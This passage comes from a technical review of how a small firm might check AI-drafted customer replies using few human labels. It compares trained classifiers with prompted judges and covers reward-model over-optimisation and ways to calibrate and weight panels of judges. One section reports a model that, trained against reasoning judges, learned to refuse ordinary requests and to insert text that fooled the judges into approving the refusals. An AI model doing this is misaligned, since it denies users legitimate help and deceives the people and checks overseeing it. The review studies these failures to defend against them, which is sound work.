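If a model judges one pair five times and is right twice, matching each right judgment with each wrong one gives six training examples from one label. These examples contain more information than the label alone because they show the model which of its own arguments led to the right answer.

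The researchers trained on 3,000 comparisons of answers to medical questions and tested on 500 others. The method was right on 83.0% of the test comparisons, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same data was right on 68.0%. The same language model was right on 51.0% with prompting alone, and GPT-4o on 81.0%. The lead over GPT-4o is only ten comparisons and could easily be chance.

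The 15-point lead over the ordinary reward model is harder to dismiss, but it needs to be replicated because a separate test gave an odd result. Removing either the weights or the repeated judgements lowered accuracy from 83.9% to between 66% and 68%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.5%, so neither part of the method helped without the other.

Tao and colleagues create synthetic comparisons without generating text. They convert each answer into an embedding, then train a small network to compress the embedding to a few numbers (they used 16) and rebuild it. Adding a little noise to the compressed version before rebuilding it produces a slightly different embedding, which stands in for a similar answer. They pair real and synthetic versions of the preferred answers with real and synthetic versions of the rejected ones, and train a reward model on all the pairs.

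Expanding a set of 1,000 conversation pairs eightfold raised the score from 1.43 to 2.20. Writing new answers with a language model and fine-tuning every parameter reached 1.93 and took 13 times as long. The embeddings had to be compressed first, because adding noise directly to the original ones gave no consistent improvement. Tao and colleagues prove that the synthetic pairs keep the right order, up to an error that grows with the noise and with how inaccurately the embeddings are rebuilt.

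Synthetic pairs were still a poor substitute for more human labels. With 100 real pairs, a fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, but 1,000 real pairs scored 1.43 with no expansion. Results also became less predictable as the synthetic share grew, with reported variation across three runs of 0.04 for a twofold expansion and 0.12 for an eightfold one. Adding noise to existing examples also can't produce a kind of mistake that is missing from them. If none of the firm's 20 rejected training drafts promises an out-of-stock item, none of the synthetic drafts will either.

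Research on "limited" data often assumes far more labels than a small organisation has:

| Work | Amount of data in the limited setting | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | About 550 to 2,500 comparisons of 100 items | Simulation |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 5,000–10,000 pairs for a language model, 40,000 for a reward model | A language model |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3,000 pairs | Existing preference data, and answers from a medical website |
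| Tao and colleagues | 1,000 pairs, with one test at 100 | Public datasets of human preferences |
| The example firm | 200 verdicts, 20 of them rejections | Its own staff |

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar drafts

A small training set makes it easier for a model to learn the wrong pattern. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such a pattern in a benchmark where a judge reads the record of an AI agent's work and identifies the step at which it went wrong. The benchmark's creators had made the failures by planting an error in each run. In one set of 311 records, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in all but one, so anyone could find the error by looking for the last step with reasoning.

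Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small language models on these records, training on four-fifths of them at a time and testing on the rest. They then left each error unchanged but added plausible reasoning after it, so that the reasoning no longer stopped at the error.

| Judge | Accuracy on the original records | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 in two runs |
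| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 99.7–100% | 35.7 and 30.9 in two runs |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2% | 9.0 |

The larger model lost only 4.5 points when the researchers tested it before fine-tuning, so the training caused most of its later loss. A held-out test set had not revealed the problem, because its records contained the same accidental clue as the training records. When the researchers added a generic filler sentence instead of relevant reasoning, the losses varied widely between runs, and some overlapped with those of prompted judges, so testing one trained model with one change could have missed the problem.

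Something similar could happen at the firm if, for example, its software saved only the first half of each rejected draft. A classifier could then learn that short drafts are bad and score perfectly on the test set. Two checks that Xu and Gao used would help. The firm can train a simple model on details that shouldn't matter, such as a draft's length, and see whether it predicts rejections suspiciously well. The firm can also change a suspected clue in the test drafts, leave the mistake alone, and see whether the classifier's output changes.

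The audit also points to a risk in writing bad drafts on purpose to make up for missing rejections. On a second benchmark, a simple classifier that read one message at a time found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Some of the classifier's gap may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure in that test was planted. Even so, a firm that trains on planted errors should at least test on natural ones.

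Even without such a flaw in the data, trained checkers often lose accuracy on inputs unlike their training data. The ordinary reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained on 3,000 general-purpose comparisons scored 61.2% on RewardBench, but 46.7% and 44.2% on two other tests, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

More data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models in their work on Skywork-Reward-V2 and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% often brought no improvement on other tests. An earlier Skywork model scored 93.1% on RewardBench but 62.2% on a test of real people's preferences.

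The firm's drafts become unfamiliar when it launches a product, changes a rule or switches to a new drafting model. A classifier trained on the old model's drafts may have learned to recognize that model's typical mistakes, and the new model will make different ones. The firm can't detect this with the old test set, which contains only old drafts, so it needs a fresh random sample after each change.

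### When the checker also selects or trains the outputs

So far, the firm has used its checker only to hold drafts for staff to read. If it also uses the checker to choose between drafts or to train the drafting model, it risks *over-optimisation*, where the checker gives outputs higher scores but people find them no better, or worse.

Even simple retries can select for drafts that the checker gets wrong. Suppose the firm's software replaces each rejected draft with a new one until the checker approves. If the drafting model can't answer a question properly, every attempt will be bad. If the checker misses 25% of bad drafts, independently each time, there is a 76% chance that it will approve one within five attempts.

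Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when outputs are optimized against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then used those to select outputs or to train the model producing them. As they optimized harder, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

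When the smaller model picked the best of *n* answers, the stand-in's score followed a simple formula:

true score = *d* × (α − β × *d*), where *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the language model would normally write. The number α reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and β how quickly its mistakes reduce the true score as *d* grows. The true score peaks when *d* is α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, picking from about 150 answers would give the highest true score, which is 1. Picking from 60,000 would lower it to 0.66, although the reward model would rate the chosen answer higher.

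Reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

That threshold probably depends on the models of the time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a similar experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The best achievable improvement followed a smooth curve from 600 comparisons upward. It grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons adds slightly more than going from 6,000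 to 60,000.

The evidence that improvement is slow is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve. For the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, and the difference was not statistically significant. The pattern also held approximately when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also derive how hard it is safe to optimize. In their theory, the permitted distance from the model's normal outputs, measured as *d*², should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For a checker that picks the best of *n* drafts, *d*² is close to log *n* − 1 when *n* is large, so with twice as many labels, the checker can safely choose from roughly twice as many drafts. The firm can't get a specific number from the theory alone, because it depends on how well labels about one kind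 of question carry over to others. But a checker trained on 200 labels should choose from far fewer drafts than one trained on 20,000.

Fine-tuned judges have the same weakness as reward models, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned smaller judges on about 164,000 scores from gpt-oss-120b, a large open model used in place of human raters, and then used those judges to train other language models. When the judges gave a score directly, the models in training eventually received nearly perfect scores from them, while gpt-oss-120b rated their outputs lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model's outputs didn't prevent it.

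With judges that reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose along with the judges' own, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one of the trained models had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled judges into approving the refusal. The trick worked on gpt-oss-120b even after the researchers added instructions against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this model's outputs above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

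Ordinary accuracy tests didn't predict which judges would stay reliable when used in training. On held-out examples, a fine-tuned judge that scored directly had an agreement of 0.88 with gpt-oss-120b, and a smaller one that reasoned before scoring had 0.86. Training with these two judges led to completely different behaviour.

The evidence doesn't support relying on a *frozen* judge, one that nobody has fine-tuned for the task, to be harder to exploit. When Liu and colleagues tried a small frozen judge, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its scores for the model in training rose quickly, but gpt-oss-120b's judgments showed only limited improvement. The misleading outputs also fooled GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, which were both frozen. Freezing a judge doesn't stop another model from learning what the judge gets wrong. It does stop the judge from learning accidental clues in the firm's labels,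 which is why the prompted judges in Xu and Gao's audit lost much less accuracy than the fine-tuned ones when the clue moved.

A panel might be harder to fool than a single judge. Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges or prompts as a possible defence, but their experiments used one judge at a time. Models share many of their mistakes, so a draft that fools one judge may well fool the others. If the firm uses any checker to choose drafts or to train the model that writes them, staff should regularly read a random sample of the results, including those with the highest scores.

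## How many labels a trained model needs to beat prompted judges

The *crossover point* is the number of human labels at which a trained model becomes more accurate than prompted judges. Below this number, the firm makes fewer mistakes by prompting judges with a written policy. Published crossover points range from about 30 labels to more than 14,000, so an average is little help to a firm with 400 labels.

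### A hundred labels on average, or thousands

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2025), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, found that small fine-tuned models needed about 100 labels on average to match or beat larger general ones. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on eight public datasets, using anywhere from 10 labels to the full training set. They prompted the general models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, with and without labelled examples. They repeated each fine-tuning 100 times and most of the prompting 20 times, with a new random draw of labels each time.

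The table compares the best model of each kind.

| Task | Classes | Labels to beat a prompt alone | The same, allowing for variation between runs | Labels to beat a prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
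| News topic (AG News) | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 |
| What a user wants (SNIPS) | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Encyclopedia topic (DBPedia) | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The average of 100 labels pools all the models. For the best models, the eight figures for beating a prompt alone average 680 labels, and BoolQ accounts for more than three quarters of the total. Neither average describes any of the tasks, since none of the eight figures falls between 40 and 350. The firm's task has two classes, so the relevant range is 350 to 4,250 labels.

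Allowing for variation in scores raises that range to between 500 and 6,000 labels. For this stricter test, Pecher and colleagues counted a trained model as ahead only if its average score minus one standard deviation was higher than the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation. The stricter range is safer for a firm, because it has only one set of labels and can't tell whether that set is unusually good. On three of the tasks, the trained models never passed this test against models prompted with examples, even with all the training data.

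The crossovers in the experiment are probably too low for two reasons. Pecher and colleagues tuned one prompt on Mistral-7B and used it for every model, so the other general models might have done better with their own prompts. Those models are also old now, and a stronger judge takes more labels to beat. But the models that a firm can fine-tune have improved too, which lowers the crossover.

### Overtaking a typed decision model

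More recent evidence comes from tests of *typed decision models* such as TypeSafe's Jev, which need no training on the caller's labels. The firm could send a draft with the options "promises a delivery date" and "does not promise a delivery date", each with a one-sentence definition, and get back probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early research on these models, Jev entered early access on 15 September 2026, and its architecture and training data are not public.

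*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that these models can follow an option's name even when its written definition differs, so the names need care. An ordinary language model that scored the same options showed the effect at least as strongly. If the firm called an option "rude" and defined it to include any reply without a greeting, the model might still flag only replies that are rude in the everyday sense.

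*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measured how many labels a trained model needs to overtake Jev on five public datasets. The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a small model of the same general type as BERT, and used the low-rank method to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model with 4 billion parameters. They counted a trained model as having overtaken Jev only when the whole 95% confidence interval for its lead was above zero. The table gives ranges because they tested only certain numbers of labels.

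| Task | Classes | Jev's score | Labels for DeBERTa to overtake Jev | Labels for Qwen3.5-4B to overtake Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 3 | 51.4 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 3 | 75.2 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Type of question (TREC-6) | 6 | 92.2 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant (HWU64) | 64 | 90.8 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
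| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 150 | 97.8 | Not clearly, even with 14,939 | 500–2,500, by 0.4 points |

The scores are macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the items in a class and is usually right when it picks that class. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. On the two assistant datasets, the models chose among 18 to 22 options that always included the right one, which is easier than choosing among all 64 or 150.

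Both studies include the type-of-question task, which allows a rough comparison of how many labels a trained model needs to beat older and newer prompted models. Pecher and colleagues' small models overtook the prompted models of 2024 with about 30 labels. Judging by average scores alone, DeBERTa needed about 765 to overtake Jev, roughly 25 times as many. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B instead reduced the number to about 150. The studies divided the data differently, so these ratios are approximate, but they suggest that a few dozen labels are no longer enough for a fine-tuned model from the BERT generation to beat a current judge.

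Qwen3.5-4B needs fewer labels than DeBERTa because it can already do much of the task from a prompt. With 100 labels, it was less than 3 points behind Jev on both assistant datasets, while DeBERTa was 62 points behind on one and 76 on the other. DeBERTa has to learn what each class means from labeled examples, and with 100 labels it saw no examples of 50 of the 150 classes in CLINC150.

The figure of 100 labels also understates how many these models used. Iqbal and colleagues chose the best version of each model on a separate set of 498 to 2,994 labelled examples, which a small firm wouldn't have. They therefore repeated the experiment, setting aside a fifth of each label budget for that choice. DeBERTa's crossovers didn't change, and Qwen3.5-4B still overtook Jev with 100 labels or fewer on hate speech and financial sentiment. On CLINC150, it now only matched Jev.

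A classifier that is more accurate than a prompted model can still give less reliable probabilities. On financial sentiment, DeBERTa overtook Jev in accuracy with 250 to 500 labels, but even with all 3,090 labels, DeBERTa's stated confidence was further from its actual accuracy than Jev's was. This matters if the firm wants to hold every draft with, say, more than a 20% chance of being bad.

A trained model that beats Jev may still do worse than the best available judge. Iqbal and colleagues left the leading general models out of their comparison. *Jev-ToM* (2026), which reviews other tests of Jev, describes an evaluation in which Jev fell well short of the best language models on many social science tasks. On such tasks, a trained model would need more labels to beat a strong judge than these figures suggest.

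### Replacing the classifiers in 24 published papers

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the model in each of 24 recent language-processing papers with Jev and wrote its questions from the paper's own label definitions. They then compared Jev's scores on the papers' 46 English test sets with the published scores.

With no labels, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46, allowing for a shortfall of up to half a point. The result depended heavily on what it was up against:

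| Test sets | Jev matched or beat the published method |
|---|---|
| Published method not trained on the paper's labels | 8 of 8 |
| Published method trained on the paper's labels | 4 of 38 |
| Two possible labels | 5 of 6 |
| More than 300 possible labels | 0 of 5 |

The researchers chose the 24 papers by hand, 15 of them as likely hard cases, so the 12 in 46 is a poor guide to classification tasks in general. The pattern does not seem specific to Jev. The researchers also ran typed decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft on 45 of the test sets, and each model fell into the same broad outcome group as Jev on at least 37 of them.

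The five successes out of six look encouraging for the firm, whose task also has two possible labels, but the exception, LifeTox, is the one most like checking customer replies. On LifeTox, where the task is to judge whether a piece of advice is safe, Jev scored 78.4 and the trained method 96.5. Several of the successes involved checking facts, where "true" and "false" need little explanation.

Jev scored below the published method on 34 test sets. Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of these shortfalls mainly to conventions that the annotators followed but the label names didn't state. In one hate speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. The count of 18 is a judgement, because a language model drafted the explanations and one of the researchers checked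 them.

With 500 training labels, a fine-tuned BERT-type model closed a median of 59% of the gap between the prompted Jev and the published method. Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger language model, closed 97% with low-rank fine-tuning on the same number of labels. Using 500 labels to improve Jev's questions and weight its answers closed 72% without training Jev, so labels can also raise the score that a trained model has to beat.

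Unstated conventions had left Jev far behind on eight of the test sets in this experiment. The fine-tuned BERT-type model overtook the prompted Jev on seven of them, so there it needed fewer labels than it used to draw level. It used more than 500, because choosing among versions of the model took another 376 to 1,000 labels.

### A trained judge against a vote of eight

Those experiments compared trained models with one prompted model at a time, but Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, compared a trained model with a panel of prompted models. To study where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer, they took 258 conversations, placed the same advertisement at four points in each answer, and showed people two versions at a time. People chose the first version, the second or a tie on six questions, such as which read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. They did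 this once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without, making 9,288 judgements each time.

The researchers prompted eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, to judge the same pairs. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the human judgements from about 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

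| Checker | Marked as sponsored | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Best single prompted judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of eight prompted judges | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The trained model beat the panel by 2.7 points in one condition and 5.3 in the other, and both differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. Voting barely improved on the best single judge, as usually happens when judges make the same mistakes.

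The judges' shared mistake here was largely one of taste. When the advertisement was not marked as sponsored, people most often preferred it late in the answer but before the end. Seven of the eight judges most often preferred it at the very end, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so far more strongly than people did. The prompt contained no information about what readers like, and a vote can't correct a wrong preference that the models share. The trained model also learned when people see no difference. With unmarked advertisements, it recognised 53% of the ties, compared with 38% for the best prompted judge and 3% for GPT-5.4.

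This result required many labels by a small organisation's standards. Training used about 7,400 human judgements in each condition, 37 times as many as the example firm's 200 training labels. The researchers then expanded them to more than 21,000 training examples, partly by swapping the order of the two versions. But the judgements came from only about 206 conversations, with 36 judgements on each, so they cover much less variety than 7,400 separate texts would. Ai and colleagues didn't train on smaller amounts, so the point where a trained model starts to beat prompted judges could be anywhere below 7,400.

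### When OpenAI recommends a written policy

OpenAI sells and releases both kinds of checker, which makes its advice about them useful. OpenAI reports that its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which apply a developer's written policy, work especially well in four situations:

- The potential harm is new or changing, so the policy has to change quickly.
- The subject is too nuanced for a small classifier.
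- The developer has too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk.
- Accurate, explained decisions matter more than speed.

The third describes the example firm, whose 40 rejections are spread over several rules. The fourth mostly describes it too, since the firm has a month to check its drafts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the results behind this advice. In the hardest test, a model had to apply several policies to each text, and its answer counted as correct only if it got every policy right. The larger safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI built it. So further training in applying policies can improve a judge considerably, even if none of the training examples come from the firm that uses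 it.

In the same report, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than the safeguard models, and suggests training one for more complex risks. It doesn't report how much better they do or how they perform with fewer labels, so the number of labels needed to beat the safeguard models could be much lower. Iqbal and colleagues' hate speech result, from a similar kind of task, suggests that it sometimes is.

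### Voting on answers to maths problems

Some research reports that a plain vote beats a trained reward model, but in a different kind of vote, where a language model solves the same maths problem many times and software picks the most common final answer. The research compares this with taking the answer from the solution scored highest by a *process reward model*, which is trained to assess each step of the reasoning.

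*Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods for five language models and several process reward models. With 32 solutions to each problem, the vote was more accurate on average than one of five reward models. With 112 solutions, on a smaller set of problems, it was more accurate than three of the five. One likely reason is over-optimisation, since every extra solution is another chance for a wrong one to get a misleadingly high score. The change in problem set may also explain some of the difference.

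Voting works well on maths problems because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to differ. But two good replies to the same customer complaint will use different words, and ten drafts may all make the same mistake, such as promising a forbidden refund. The maths results are therefore not evidence that a panel of judges will beat a classifier at checking the firm's replies.

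### What moves the crossover

Studies disagree on how **the number of classes** affects the number of labels needed. In Iqbal and colleagues' experiments, trained models needed more labels to beat prompted judges when there were more classes. With a fixed number of labels, more classes mean fewer examples of each. In those experiments, 2,500 labels came to about 833 per class on the three-class tasks and 17 per class on CLINC150. Pecher and colleagues found the opposite, with two-class tasks needing the most labels.

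The two findings are consistent if the number of labels needed depends mainly on how much room for improvement the prompted model leaves. Jev was already right almost every time on CLINC150, so even a well-trained classifier could do little better. On hate speech it scored 51.4, so it was easy to beat. Pecher and colleagues' hardest task for a trained model was BoolQ, which depends on understanding language well, an area where general models have an advantage. Neither study separated these influences, so this is only a plausible reading, but it suggests that a firm should measure its judges before estimating how many labels it needs.

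**Whether people can write the standard down** has the clearest effect. Jev matched the published methods mainly where the label's name made its meaning clear, and it fell short most often because of unstated conventions. Writing the conventions down helps, but perhaps not enough. Šuppa and Kopčan added 65 sentences stating such conventions to Jev's questions, which raised the average score by 2.5 points. Their full method, which uses labels to improve the questions, raised it by 14.4. They also couldn't predict from a task's description whether its labels would be plain enough for a prompt, so the firm will have to try a prompt to find out.

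A trained model needs fewer labels to overtake a prompted judge when the labels reflect **local taste**, which general knowledge doesn't supply. This happened in the advertising experiment and with hate speech. HateXplain's annotators called 31% of posts hate speech, while Jev and two similar models gave that class an average probability of between 44% and 58%, so the models drew the line between offensive and hateful in a different place. Even a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words overtook Jev on this task with 500 to 1,000 labels, though it never did on the other four tasks.

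The base rate affects how informative each label is. The uncertainty in the average difference between rejected and approved drafts depends on 1/*a* + 1/*b*, where *a* is the number of rejections and *b* the number of approvals. By this measure, the firm's 200 training labels are as informative as about 72 evenly split ones, and all 400 would be as informative as about 144.

None of these studies tested how the base rate affects the crossover, but Iqbal and colleagues resampled their test sets to simulate thousands of changes in the base rate after training. On average, the gap between Jev's stated confidence and its accuracy grew by at most one percentage point more than DeBERTa's did. Moderate drift in the base rate is therefore little reason to prefer either kind of checker, although single large changes sometimes raised the error rate among confident answers by more than 20 points.

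### Where 40 rejections put the example firm

The firm probably has too few labels for a trained model to beat a prompted judge. On the easier two-class tasks in Pecher and colleagues' study, a trained model needed 350 labels to beat a prompt alone. If those labels were evenly split between the classes, the firm would need about 970 random drafts, including 97 rejections, to have as much information. It has 200 for training, and would have only 400 if it also trained on its test set. Reading another 570 would take less than ten hours, so the firm may be able to get enough. But if its task is more like BoolQ, it would need nearly 12,000 drafts, which would take almost 200 hours to read.

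The judges' own accuracy gives a second estimate. Each judge in the example catches 75% of bad drafts and wrongly holds 5% of good ones, for a macro F1 of about 82. That is between Jev's scores on financial sentiment, where DeBERTa overtook it with 250 to 500 labels, and on the type-of-question task, where DeBERTa needed 1,000 to 2,500. A majority vote of three such judges, with the shared mistakes described earlier, would score about 89, so a panel would be harder to overtake than one judge. Scores on tasks with different numbers of classes aren't strictly comparable, but both estimates suggest that beating a single judge takes roughly a thousand labels.

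Fine-tuning a general language model of about 4 billion parameters gives the firm its best chance of an earlier crossover. Such a model reached the crossover with 100 labels or fewer on the two tasks where Jev was weakest. The 100 hate speech labels would have included about 31 posts that people called hateful, but the firm has only 20 rejections to train on. An early crossover is most likely if staff reject drafts for a consistent reason that nobody has managed to write into the policy, and least likely if the 40 rejections have a dozen unrelated causes with three or four examples each.

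The firm may also be unable to tell when its trained model starts to beat the prompted judges, because with only 20 rejected test drafts it can detect only large differences. A sudden large lead would be suspicious, since Xu and Gao's fine-tuned judges got theirs from an accidental clue in the data.

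## Using a few labels to correct, weight or route model votes

The example firm probably has too few labels to train a model that beats its judges, but it can leave the judges unchanged and use the labels to fit a few numbers that turn their verdicts into decisions, instead of taking a plain vote. By the rule of thumb for ordinary regression, 20 rejections are enough to fit about two such numbers.

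Suppose the firm runs its three judges on the 200 labelled drafts outside the test set, and they do as well as on the test set. Each judge rejects 15 of the 20 bad drafts and 9 of the 180 good ones, and all three approve the same four bad drafts.

### Setting the vote threshold

Deciding how many rejections should hold a draft takes the fewest labels. The firm sorts its drafts by the number of judges that rejected them:

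| Judges that reject the draft | Drafts staff rejected | Drafts staff approved | Share that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 159 | 2.5% |
| One | 0 | 15 | 0% |
| Two | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Three | 13 | 0 | 100% |

The right threshold depends on how long a mistake takes to fix compared with reading a draft. If reading a draft takes one minute and fixing a bad reply takes ten, reading is worthwhile whenever a draft has more than a 10% chance of being bad. In that case, the firm should hold drafts that two or three judges reject. Staff would then read 5,500 drafts a month, 4,000 of them bad, which would take about 92 hours.

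None of the 15 drafts with a single rejection was bad, but with so few examples the true share of bad drafts could be as high as 20%. Holding these drafts would add more than 60 hours of reading a month, so the majority rule is a reasonable default until staff have read more of them.

The more options a firm compares, the more labels it needs to pick the best one. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a standard bound on the loss from picking a worse option by chance. With *m* options and *n* labels, the bound is proportional to √(log *m* / *n*). For the same bound, choosing among 42 combinations of judges and methods, as in the paper's main tests, therefore takes about 3.4 times as many labels as choosing among three thresholds.

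### Correcting stated confidence

A judge can also state the probability that a draft is bad, which would let the firm set a finer threshold than a count of votes allows. But that probability may be far from accurate. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, asked three models whether passages from company accounts met particular accounting rules. When the models disagreed, GPT-4.1's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 81 percentage points.

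The usual correction, *Platt scaling*, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

corrected log-odds = *a* × stated log-odds + *b*

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is −1, a stated 90% becomes 52% and a stated 10% becomes 11%. This judge is overconfident when it states 90% and about right when it states 10%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) also gives a version with three numbers, which can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts.

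As long as *a* is positive, Platt scaling keeps the drafts in the same order, so it can't fix a judge that ranks them wrongly. GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" in 95.5% of the disputed accounting cases. Akasukpe and colleagues fitted a similar rescaling without human labels, but it only reduced the gap between GPT-4.1's confidence and accuracy to 51 points.

### Weighting the judges

If some judges are better than others, labels can show how much each vote should count. For a judge that was right on *c* labelled items and wrong on *d*, Li uses the weight log((*c* + 1)/(*d* + 1)). A judge that was right on 186 of 200 items gets a weight of 2.5. One that was right on 8 of 10 gets 1.1, slightly less than its 80% accuracy alone would justify, because ten items are weak evidence. A judge that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote, so in theory a judge that is right 30%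 of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time.

This formula would work badly for the firm because it treats both kinds of error alike. Software that approved every draft would get a weight of 2.2, nearly as much as a real judge.

Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the weights to the votes and the staff decisions together:

log-odds that a draft is bad = *b* + *w*ₐ*A* + *w*ᵦ*B* + *w*꜀*C*

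Here *A* is 1 if judge A rejects the draft and 0 if it approves, and likewise for B and C. In the firm's data, A and B share six errors, A and C share five, and B and C share seven. Fitting the regression gives *b* = −4.2 and weights of 2.4 for A, 1.7 for B and 2.2 for C. If A and C reject a draft and B approves it, the log-odds are −4.2 + 2.4 + 2.2 = 0.4, which is a 60% chance that the draft is bad.

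| Judges that reject | Staff rejected | Staff approved | Fitted chance of being bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 159 | 1.5% |
| A | 0 | 6 | 14% |
| B | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| C | 0 | 5 | 12% |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 48% |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 3 | 43% |
| All three | 13 | 0 | 89% |

The three judges are equally accurate, but A gets the largest weight because it shares the fewest mistakes with the others. That principle is right, but the differences between these weights could easily be chance. Each weight has a standard error of about 0.8, so the data can't distinguish 2.4 from 1.7. Giving every judge a weight of 2.1 fits almost as well and leaves only two numbers to estimate. A draft's chance of being bad is then 1.5%, 11%, 50% or 89% when zero, one, two or three judges reject it. With any of these weights, the four bad drafts that every judge approved are still accepted.

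Zhu and colleagues tested how complex a method for combining model verdicts can be when labels are limited. They used seven models, most of them small, as judges on four benchmarks. They compared simple methods, such as a calibrated average or one weight per judge, with a table that estimates a separate probability for every combination of verdicts. The simple methods had a lower average error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and 11 of those differences were too large to attribute to chance. Some differences were tiny. On a set of public chatbot votes, with 400 labels for fitting, the squared error was 0.2324 for the simple methods and 0.2331 for the table.

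The table did much better on invented data where the right answer depended on a particular combination of six verdicts. Its error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover every combination. The firm's 200 labels include only two drafts that A and C alone rejected, so a table would have to estimate the probability for that combination from two examples.

The smallest budgets in these tests were 20 to 50 labels, but those covered only fitting. Choosing the judges and comparing the methods took another 200 to 600. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of the labels to choose judges, half to fit the weights and a quarter to compare methods. With the firm's 200 labels, that would leave 50 for the comparison, five of them rejections. The firm would do better to commit in advance to equal weights and use all 200 labels to set the threshold.

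Li argues for keeping weak judges in the panel, reporting that calibrating all the judges together works better than keeping only the most accurate ones. The figures are hard to believe. The reported average loss on one benchmark is 0.016, and a wrong verdict adds at least 0.69 to the loss, so the calibrated panel would have to be right at least 97.7% of the time. The same panel was right 73.9% of the time before calibration.

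### Weighting separate questions about each output

A firm can ask a judge several narrow questions about a reply, instead of whether it is acceptable, and learn from labels how much each answer matters. Cao, Liu and colleagues tested this in *JudgeProfile* (September 2026). They gave 21 models 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public sources. Each model chose the better reply overall and also compared the pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and warmth. Asking about every attribute with the replies in both orders took 182.7 million calls.

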